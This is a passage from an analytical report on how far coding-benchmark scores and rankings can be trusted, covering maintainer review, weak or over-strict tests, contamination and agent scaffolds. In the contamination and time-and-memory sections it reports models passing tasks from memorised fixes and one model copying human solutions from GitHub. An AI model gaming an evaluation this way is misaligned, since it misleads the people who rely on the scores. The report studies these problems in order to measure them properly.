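The correlation also depends on the source of the SWE-bench Verified scores. Eight of the SWE-Milestone models were also tested in the official February 2026 run that Willison describes. For these eight, the correlation with the SWE-Milestone score is 0.93 using Vals AI's figures and 0.49 using the official ones, even though both runs used the scaffold mini-SWE-agent. Much of the difference comes from MiniMax M2.5, which tied for second in the official run but came sixth of the eight in Vals AI's and seventh on SWE-Milestone.

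CAIS tested only four of the SlopCodeBench models on SWE-Bench Pro, so there is less to compare. If the GPT models' scores come from Codex, their developer's own scaffold, the four models rank in the same order as they do for new work on SlopCodeBench, except that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 swap first and second place.

The size of a model's lead on single tasks carries over to successive changes less reliably than the ranking does. Opus 4.7 led Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, but on SlopCodeBench both models met the new requirements on 20.9% of steps. Opus 4.7 passed every test on 16 steps and Opus 4.6 on 19. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, when all tests had to pass, GPT-5.6 Luna's average lead over DeepSeek V4 Flash across the five scaffolds was 8.7 points when both models built on developers' code and 2.7 points when each built on its own.

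Among the newest models, the largest reversal is between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra led by 17 points on the single tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, but on Multi-step SWE it solved 6.9% of the tasks to Fable's 17.8%. Almost all of Fable's lead comes from the 18 tasks about making code faster, where it solved 45.8% and Astra 5.6%. On the other 51 tasks, Fable solved 7.8% and Astra 7.4%, by this report's calculation, while Opus 5.5 still led with 12.7%.

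Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the current leaderboard for SlopCodeBench, nearly reverses the four models' order on Multi-step SWE. In November 2026, it showed Astra passing every test on 16.3% of steps, GPT-6.1 Sol on 14.8%, Opus 5.5 on 14.3% and Fable 5.1 on 13.3%, taking each model's best run by that measure. Only six steps out of 196 separate Astra from Fable 5.1. These results give a team with years of feature requests ahead little reason to choose one over the other, but a team that mainly needs faster code has a strong reason to try Fable.

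## Does a passed benchmark task mean the problem was properly solved?

Most of the scores compared so far come from hidden tests, which run an agent's code on a limited set of inputs without anyone reading the code. A project's maintainers read a change before they merge it, so one way to check a resolve rate is to ask them to review the changes that passed.

In a study published in March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Two of the maintainers were from scikit-learn, one was from Sphinx and one was from the testing tool pytest. Most of the changes had passed the hidden tests, and METR counted any that failed as rejected. The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood before the real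 fix. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them which changes came from people and which from models.

### The human baseline

Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 changes written by people. These were the fixes from which the benchmark was built, and the projects had merged every one of them years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

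adjusted rate = share of tasks with an accepted change / 0.68

A model whose changes are accepted on 34% of the tasks gets an adjusted rate of 50%. Test scores need no such adjustment because all the human fixes pass the tests.

After the adjustment, test scores were on average 24.2 points higher than acceptance rates (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks but had an acceptable change on only about 23%, or about 33% after the adjustment. METR summarizes this as roughly half of the passing changes being unfit to merge.

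The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, which would put the average adjusted rate between 28% and 42%, still well below 58%. The choice of baseline doesn't affect the models' ranking, because METR divides every model's rate by the same number.

METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met this standard. The models' scores under this standard were still only about half their test scores.

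### Why maintainers turned changes down

The maintainers could give three main reasons for a rejection: the change didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or the code was poor (for example, verbose or inconsistent with the project's conventions). The mix of reasons varied by model, and test scores often didn't show where a new model had improved.

Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 tasks, nine more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Instead, more of its failures were due to code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed the tests on only three more tasks than Opus 4, and most of its improvement was in code quality. A buyer who relied on test scores would have overestimated the first upgrade and probably underestimated the second.

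GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks, level with Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, but the maintainers found its code quality substantially weaker than the Claude models'. METR's estimates of each model's time horizon show how this difference in quality could affect a ranking. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

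| Model | Changes that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5 leads on both measures, but GPT-5 falls from second place to joint last. The rank correlation between the two horizons is 0.46, which means little with only five models. METR warns that the horizons are unstable because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length and the estimates extrapolate beyond that range. The large drop in every horizon is much better established than the order of the models in the last column.

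There is weak evidence that the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates is widening. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. For models that set a record at release alone, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the gap appeared to narrow.

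METR doesn't treat its results as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor normally revises a change after review, and better prompts might prevent many of the complaints about style. The reviewers also worked without the automatic checks that projects normally run on a proposed change, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. All the models ran in the same scaffold, and the newest dates from 2025. METR says it isn't claiming that benchmarks are uninformative or useless for comparing models, but it warns that a score of 60% doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of a project's issues without help.

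### Wrong solutions that pass

Some of the changes that METR's maintainers rejected had not fixed the problem. Such a change can still pass the hidden tests because the programmer who wrote them meant to check one particular fix and had no reason to anticipate other people's mistakes.

For example, one task from the web framework Django involved the "Save as new" button, which copies a record in Django's administration pages. The button appeared for users with permission to change records, but it should have depended on permission to add them, because copying a record creates a new one. One agent, running Claude 4 Sonnet, made the button require both permissions. This wrongly hid it from users who could add records but not change them. The change passed because the original tests didn't include such a user.

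Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, built a system that looks for such gaps and fills them. It works in two stages:

1. GPT-5 writes extra tests based on the issue, the human fix and the original tests. The system finds lines of code connected to the fix that no test has run yet, and asks for tests that run them.
2. GPT-5 then writes deliberately faulty versions of the fix that still pass. Three language models vote on whether each version really behaves differently from the human fix. For those that do, GPT-5 writes a test that catches the fault.

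The researchers used new tests to regrade the top thirty entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as it stood at the end of 2025. About one in five of the changes that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041) failed the new ones. The researchers examined 100 of these failures by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and all thirty entries changed rank. The leader dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first to fifth. The rank correlation between the old and new order was 0.82. It was 0.98 with an earlier method, UTBoost, which had found weak tests in only 10 tasks, compared with 251 here.

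The new tests were also faulty for 53 of the 500 tasks, because a solution could pass only if it matched incidental details of the human fix. In one pytest task, the human fix cut a displayed value to 42 characters, and a new test failed any solution that displayed more, though the issue gave no limit. The researchers corrected these tests by hand before calculating the figures above. Excluding the 53 tasks instead gives a correlation of 0.86.

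The reshuffle is less alarming because the thirty entries started within 8.4 points of one another, so almost any change to the tests would have moved many of them. In the same study, Yu and colleagues also regraded 29 models that had all run in the same simple scaffold and whose original scores were spread much more widely, from 8.0% to 74.4%. Every model lost between a fifth and about a third of its passes, which lowered scores by up to 19 points. But the order of these widely spaced models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between the old and new rankings and no model moving more than three places.

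Harder benchmarks don't necessarily have better tests. In a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, new tests caught at least one wrong solution in 97, and scores fell by 16.5 points on average.

### Correct solutions that fail

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a February 2026 audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and a second team checked any fault they found. The reviewers judged about 82 of the tasks (59.4%) seriously flawed.

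The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that enforced details missing from the description. One task was to make pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, take account of type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention. A working solution that gives the function a different name fails before any test runs.

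In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. A task from the algebra library SymPy describes one bug in a function that finds roots, but the original pull request fixed three, and the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, and the true share of flawed tasks could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Epoch AI had earlier put the share at 5% to 10%. METR also found a smaller problem. Its maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid fix for only one issue. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where over-strict tests should be most common. METR's sample wasn't random, and one case in 27 is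 compatible with a true rate of up to 19%.

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it withdrew that advice in July. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect, and OpenAI had them reviewed in two ways. In one review, agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers per task, working separately from the agents, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI based its 30% estimate on these two reviews.

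Faults in SWE-Bench Pro can make scores too low or too high. Over-strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions make good work fail, while tests that check too little let incomplete work pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the agents' 4.1%. Both figures are far below the 97 of 150 tasks (65%) that Yu and colleagues found, partly because they counted a task if the new tests caught even one agent's mistake, while the engineers looked only at tasks that the filter had already flagged.

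OpenAI sells models that compete on these leaderboards, but other researchers report similar problems. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), by a team from Duke University, Together AI and Stanford University, used agents to check 168 benchmarks and found critical problems in more than a quarter of the tasks. Removing the flawed tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the rankings. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered scores on the same benchmark, so flawed tasks and weak tests distort its published scores in opposite directions.

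### When a grading fault changes the order

A little algebra shows when these faults matter for a ranking. Suppose a model properly solves a share s of the tasks. Let f be the share of its wrong solutions that the tests accept, and g the share of its correct solutions that they reject. Its score is then

score = s(1 − g) + (1 − s)f = f + s(1 − f − g)

If f and g are the same for every model and add up to less than 1, the score always rises with s, so the ranking is correct. The scores themselves and the gaps between them can still be wrong. With f = 0.3 and g = 0.1, a model that properly solves 60% of the tasks scores 66%, and one that solves 50% scores 60%, so a ten-point gap shrinks to six. A model that properly solves 75% scores exactly 75% because the two kinds of error cancel out, even though many of its solutions were misjudged.

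The order can change only if f or g differs between models. The two leaders in the study by Yu and colleagues are an example, if we take the stronger tests as correct. The original leader, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, properly solved 62.2% of the tasks. The original tests also accepted 44% of its wrong solutions (f = 0.44), which added 16.6 percentage points to its score. The runner-up, live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro, properly solved 65.4%, and the original tests accepted 35% of its wrong solutions. It solved more tasks but came second because the tests accepted a smaller share of its wrong solutions. If they had accepted 44% of them, it would have scored 80.6% and come first.

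A small difference in f can swap two agents whose true success rates are three points apart. Swapping agents thirty points apart would take a huge difference, which is why the order of the 29 models barely changed. For a buyer comparing close rivals, it matters whether one of them tends to write code that passes tests but that a person would judge wrong. METR's finding about GPT-5 suggests that models differ in this way.

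Over-strict tests can also favour particular models. A test that requires a function name the task description doesn't mention will reject nearly every solution except those from models that guess the name or have memorised it.

### Models that have seen the answers

SWE-bench Verified is made from public code, which developers also use to train models. A model's training data may therefore include the human fix or the whole task, which researchers call contamination.

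OpenAI first noticed in its own models that passing a task can depend on what the model remembers about the project. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the hidden tests require a Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it included the parameter because it remembered Django adding it around version 4.1.

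OpenAI then tested models from three companies for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the description, fix and tests for each task, and up to 15 turns to draw out memorized details from the model being tested. One language model judged how much new detail appeared in each answer, and another checked whether GPT-5's prompts had revealed the answer. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact fix for one task from a short piece of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of both the description and the fix from the task's identifier alone.

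This shows that all three models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but not how many points each gained from it. OpenAI published examples but no count for each model. If exposure helped all three equally, it raised their scores without changing their order.

Later results suggest that the effect on score levels could be large. Claude Opus 5 reached 97.0% on Vals AI's leaderboard, failing 15 of the 500 tasks. It must have passed at least about 67 of the 82 or so tasks that OpenAI's engineers found seriously flawed. Some of those tasks may be more solvable than the engineers thought, and a strong model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the conventions of the surrounding code. But skill alone does not easily explain a near-perfect score on a benchmark with this many flawed tasks.

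Liu and colleagues audited the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and found no sign of contamination. They reasoned that models that had memorised solutions should do better on older tasks, which have been public for longer. The correlation between a task's year and the top ten's success rate was −0.069 (95% interval −0.148 to +0.012), so the leaders did slightly better on older tasks, but the effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

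This is weak evidence against contamination. SWE-bench came out in 2023 and the leading entries date from 2025, so even the newest tasks had long been public when developers trained the models. A model could have seen all of them, in which case a task's age would make no difference. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that age is only a proxy. They also cite an experiment by Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam in which models had to name the faulty file after reading only the issue. The models were right 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 53% of the time on projects outside the benchmark. Familiarity is the more natural explanation for that gap, though part of it could arise because some projects are easier to navigate.

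OpenAI's examples are direct evidence of memorised solutions, so they deserve more weight than the missing age effect. Neither result shows whether contamination changed the order of the leading models. Comparing public and private tasks of the same kind is a better test of that. GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks but not on its private code, which could be due to unequal exposure to the public tasks, chance or a difference between the codebases. When OpenAI ran its contamination check on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

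### Grading whether a maintainer would merge the change

Some newer benchmarks try to grade solutions as a project's maintainers would. The most prominent is FrontierCode, which Lu, Pan and colleagues presented in June 2026 in *Introducing FrontierCode*. More than 20 maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the agent also gets the project's general rules for tests and style, as a human contributor would.

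For each task, the maintainer lists criteria and marks as blockers those that a change must meet to be merged. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets. Tests check behaviour, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. The graders also run the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because tests that pass there can't detect the problem the agent was asked to fix. Another check limits which files the agent may touch and how much it may add.

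A language model can adapt the tests, or sometimes the application code, to fit the agent's version, so that good solutions aren't rejected just for using a different name. This addresses the fault that OpenAI found in the pyreverse task, but it also creates a risk that the model will fix a real mistake while editing code to fit the tests.

One task is to add a function called `LOG_WARNING` to a C++ program and use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the change scores zero, although it would pass a test of the program's output.

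The example also shows that a quality standard can resemble an over-strict test, since both reject working code. They differ in whether a careful programmer could have worked out the requirement. Nobody could infer the name `get_annotation` from the issue, but the request to use the new function for every warning does suggest using it for each whole message. Other requirements will be less clear-cut. METR's reviewers turned down almost a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged, so one maintainer's list of criteria may not match what a colleague would decide.

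The grading produced much lower scores than developers were reporting on SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.8 came first, with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 51.8% on all 150. On the hardest 50, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. Opus 4.8 also led GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, so the stricter grading didn't change the order of these two models. It did change the ratio between their scores, with Opus 4.8 scoring more than twice as high as GPT-5.5 on the hardest 50 tasks.

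Cognition, which owns FrontierCode, has a commercial interest in the results because it sells the coding agent Devin and used a FrontierCode score to advertise its own model, SWE-2. The tasks are private, which protects them from contamination but also prevents outsiders from checking them. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than its rivals, but they describe this figure in one place as covering only wrong solutions that pass and in another as also covering correct solutions that fail. They don't report how often maintainers would merge the changes that clear every blocker. METR made that comparison for SWE-bench Verified. Without it, FrontierCode's claim to measure mergeability depends on how carefully its criteria were written.

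Differences in how the models ran also affect the comparison. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which describes the next version of the benchmark, some models ran in their developers' own scaffolds and others in mini-SWE-agent or Devin. Each model's score comes from the effort setting at which it did best. Agents can use the internet in that version, but runs that looked up a solution score zero.

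The October version, FrontierCode 2.0, gives some reassurance about favouritism. Cognition added security fixes and performance work, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than before. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell furthest of the six models listed and came last. A company would be unlikely to publish that result if it had tuned the benchmark to favour its own model.

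## How much of a score comes from the model, and how much from the software around it?

A model needs a scaffold, the software around it, to produce a finished change. The scaffold sends the model instructions, runs the commands it outputs, controls how much of the results to send back, and ends the attempt. A leaderboard score therefore reflects both the model and the scaffold, even if the table lists only the model.

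*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares three scaffolds that make these choices differently. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and about 800 tokens of instructions. Claude Code adds tools for reading, searching and editing files, and sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step. OpenCode has similar tools and sends 7,000. When a conversation grows too long for the model, Claude Code and OpenCode shorten it and continue, while mini-SWE-agent ends the attempt.

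Details of the scaffold can decide whether an agent solves a task. Qwen3.8-27B sometimes writes a response longer than the scaffold allows. Claude Code then prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode doesn't. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. On 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the model solved about 78% in Claude Code and 70% in OpenCode.

### One model in nine scaffolds

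In their audit of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Liu and colleagues tried to identify the model and scaffold behind each entry. Only 61 of the 134 entries listed a single model in a usable form. Those 61 entries covered 55 different pairings of 30 models with 34 scaffolds.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks across nine scaffolds, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The top thirty leaderboard entries span only 8.8 points. The median range was 15.6 points for the same model in different scaffolds and 12.0 points for different models in the same scaffold, counting only models that appeared in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that ran several models.

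These ranges also reflect differences between submissions that used the same model and scaffold. Five pairings had more than one submission, and the scores for the same pairing differed by a median of 5.4 points. Three submissions of the scaffold EPAM AI/Run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, so a scaffold's name doesn't identify a fixed piece of software.

The data are also observational. Teams chose their own models and put different amounts of work into their scaffolds, and the entries date from 2023 to 2025. Entries with the same model can differ by 29.8 points, but a developer who swapped one scaffold for another wouldn't necessarily see a change of that size.

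### When the better scaffold depends on the model

If every scaffold added a fixed number of points, a reader could subtract them and recover a ranking of the models. To test this, Liu and colleagues calculated the interaction between two scaffolds, s₁ and s₂, and two models, m₁ and m₂:

interaction = [score(s₁, m₁) − score(s₂, m₁)] − [score(s₁, m₂) − score(s₂, m₂)]

The interaction between model and scaffold is the amount by which the gap between two scaffolds changes from one model to another. Nine interactions could be tested with the leaderboard's entries, and six were significant after Holm's correction. In some cases the better scaffold for one model was the worse one for another. For example, EPAM AI/Run beat Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to it with GPT-4o, an interaction of about 75 tasks, or 15 points.

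Newer results from Liu and Han show how a reversal affects a model ranking. The table gives the number of tasks solved, averaged over two runs, out of the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that human screeners rated hardest.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| HY4-Preview | 25.0 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 20.5 | 27.0 |

HY4 leads DeepSeek by 4.5 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and trails it by 4.5 in OpenCode. Switching from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode raises DeepSeek's score by 6.5 tasks and lowers HY4's by 2.5, so no fixed adjustment can convert one set of scores to the other. A leaderboard that listed HY4's OpenCode score beside DeepSeek's mini-SWE-agent score would rank HY4 first, although DeepSeek scores higher when both use OpenCode.

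This is an extreme case, measured on few tasks. HY4 solved 21 tasks in one OpenCode run and 24 in the other, so its gap between scaffolds could be due to chance. DeepSeek's gap is better established, with a 90% interval of 7 to 23 points. But on the larger set of 445 tasks, DeepSeek's scores with the same two scaffolds differed by less than 2 points.

### Can the scaffold matter more than the model?

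*Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov et al., 2026) argues that current benchmarks combine the effects of the model, the scaffold and the test environment in one score, then credit that score to the model. Its main example is Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 79.8% on Terminal-Bench in the ForgeCode scaffold and 58.0% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. The paper proposes that leaderboards record the versions of the model, scaffold, environment and tasks, and require at least one comparison in which something other than the model changes.

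They accept that a score for the whole system reflects real use, since developers also use a model inside a scaffold, but they object to treating that score as a property of the model. The Terminal-Bench scores support this objection, but they are also leaderboard entries, and some teams may have spent longer than others tuning their scaffolds to the benchmark.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) avoid that problem with a controlled experiment in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They ran three models in three scaffolds, twice each, on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The minimal scaffold could not retry after an error. The improved one added retries and shortened the conversation, and the full one also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state.

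| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Switching scaffolds changed each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, compared with only 2.5 to 5 points for switching models within a scaffold. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks, the scaffold often matters more than the choice between models that are about equally capable.

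The study's design makes that result likely, because it compares models with similar scores on another leaderboard, using scaffolds built to differ as much as possible. The study also counts six reversals in nine comparisons of two models across two scaffolds, but some of the gaps are only half a point. Three equally good models would produce four or five such reversals on average by chance.

Studies of finished products find much smaller effects. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the same model and scaffold. Changing the model altered 26%. No scaffold was best for every model. On the larger task set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with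 a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found much the same on a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro with 642 tasks. Three open-weight models each ran in three scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. The scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variance in whether an agent solved a task, the model for 2.7% and the task itself for 32%. Most of the rest was variation between runs. The gap between a model's scores in its best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, so a small average effect doesn't guarantee a small effect for a particular model.

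The scaffold often affects cost more than success rate. In the experiment by Liu and Han, GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports that tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points.

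### Do better models depend less on the scaffold?

On bug fixes, the scaffold (the software around the model) generally affects scores less when the model is stronger. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected SWE-bench Verified results for the same models in different scaffolds. OpenHands scored 13.6 points above mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points above with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), lists a 2-point gap between mini-SWE-agent and the developer's own scaffold for the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

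Hu and colleagues then ran ten models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 300 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. For the Qwen models, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6 points with the weakest model to 2.7 with the strongest. For the DeepSeek models, OpenCode hardly helped the weakest, helped those in the middle more, and led by only 0.6 points with the strongest. A weak model may not be able to use OpenCode's extra tools, while a strong one can solve most of the same tasks without them.

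The pattern reversed on ProgramBench, where the agent writes a whole program that has to behave like an existing one. Only the strongest models consistently did better in OpenCode. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent and 51.7 in OpenCode, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 45.1 to 52.5. In tests that added one tool at a time, helper agents designed for this kind of task raised Qwen's score by 5.9 points, but automatically shortening the conversation lowered it by 4.9, probably because the model lost requirements it still needed.

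Results outside coding also suggest that scaffold effects don't generally shrink as models improve. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes an experiment by Starace on GAIA, a test of general assistants. At the harder level, the most capable model gained the most from the scaffold, although Starace had predicted that better models would gain less. A buyer who mainly needs bug fixes can therefore worry less about the scaffold than one who wants an agent to build large programs.

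### Is a common scaffold fair?

If every model runs in the same scaffold, differences in their scores can't come from differences between scaffolds. The shared scaffold can still favour some models, because developers reportedly train some of theirs for particular scaffolds, according to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026). Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models trained on one scaffold's records scored up to 29 points lower in another.

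If this were a large problem for the leading models, they should do better in their developers' own scaffolds. Several comparisons show no such advantage. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 outperformed METR's own scaffolds. On the 53 tasks of *SWE-Serve* (2026), which involve software for running language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% in Codex and Opus 5 scored 69.8% in Claude Code, a difference of about two tasks.

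In other results, however, Opus models scored higher in Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues cite SWE-Bench Pro scores for Opus 4.5 of 45.9% in Scale AI's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. Opus 4.7 also gained 10 points from Claude Code on SWE Atlas's refactoring tasks. A common scaffold is a reasonable default for comparing models, but it can understate how well a particular model performs in its usual product.

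Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) points out that most benchmark scaffolds are minimal, while developers add instruction files, extensions and links to internal documentation to theirs. A model that does well with a short prompt may choose badly when it has many tools, and a lower-ranked model may do better.

### Time, memory, tokens and effort

Two runs with the same model and scaffold can still have different limits. Dan and colleagues gave each agent 50 minutes per task. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 tasks, but on 65 of these the unfinished change already passed. Even if more time had turned the other 13 into successes, its score would have risen only from 94.9% to 96.9%, matching GPT-6 Astra.

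Memory and processor limits can have a larger effect. Anthropic found that changing them shifted scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 6 points. According to ZenML's summary of the experiment, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), providing up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented crashes unrelated to the agent's work, which made scores more accurate. Resources beyond that made the test easier by helping agents solve tasks they had previously failed. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to set new limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

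To test the effect of the token limit, Liu and Han reran the 73 tasks on which OpenCode had cut off Qwen's responses, twice with the old limit and twice with a higher one. Successes rose from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts, which suggests that the old limit caused some of the failures, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

The same study shows that the effect of reasoning can depend on the scaffold. Turning off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before each answer lowered its score on the 45 hardest tasks by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, but raised it by 2 to 3 points, or only one or two tasks, in Claude Code and OpenCode. Evaluators can't always keep this setting equal because, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, some scaffolds fix or adjust a model's reasoning effort in ways that neither users nor evaluators can correct.

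Internet access may matter more than any of these limits, because the real fixes for public tasks are online. In an early test for the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the human solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are almost 16% of the original 731 tasks, so a model tested with internet access could appear far ahead of an equally good one tested without it.

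### Faults between the scaffold and the tests

Sometimes the tests don't run on the code the agent changed. The Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026) describes such a fault in its own set-up. SWE-bench installs each project in a folder called `/testbed`, but OpenHands copied the files to `/workspace` and the agent worked there. Python still loaded the project from `/testbed`, so the tests ran on the old code without any of the agent's changes.

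The team also checked whether the human fixes passed, as they should by definition. In its first set-up, only 454 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified fixes passed. Re-downloading the official test environments raised this to 481. In a clean environment outside the company network, 491 fixes passed in all ten runs, two passed in nine, and seven never passed.

FeatBench, a set of 156 tasks that ask for new features, had much worse problems. On average, only 37% of the human fixes passed. After the team repaired part of the environment, 83% passed and GPT-5's score rose from 21.8% to 41.0%. Further repairs and the removal of one task raised the pass rate for human fixes to 99.8%. GPT-5's first score therefore included failures caused by missing software and badly configured tests rather than by the model.

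Faults that affect every agent matter less for a ranking. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised scores by up to 12 points, but the rankings of 19 agents before and after the repairs had a rank correlation of 0.958.

Some faults lower scores only on certain scaffolds. In the scaffold comparison by Dan and colleagues, Pi and OpenCode used a different version of Node from the one used for grading. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt part of the project with the scaffold's version, and the grading program then crashed. No attempts with mini-SWE-agent failed this way.

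The Centre for Software Excellence recommends two checks before testing a model. For every task, the human fix should pass and an empty change should fail. To catch a fault like the one with `/workspace`, a team would have to send the human fix through the same scaffold and folders as the agent's work.

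## Does the ranking hold for the requests developers actually make?

An agent working on SWE-bench Verified starts from a bug report written for other programmers. A developer may give the same agent only a pasted error message and the word "fix". If some models are better than others at working out what such a request means, the ranking could change. Researchers have looked for such changes by rewording existing benchmark tasks and by building new tasks from developers' logged sessions. Companies that sell coding tools can also track what developers do with the agent's output.

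### What developers ask for

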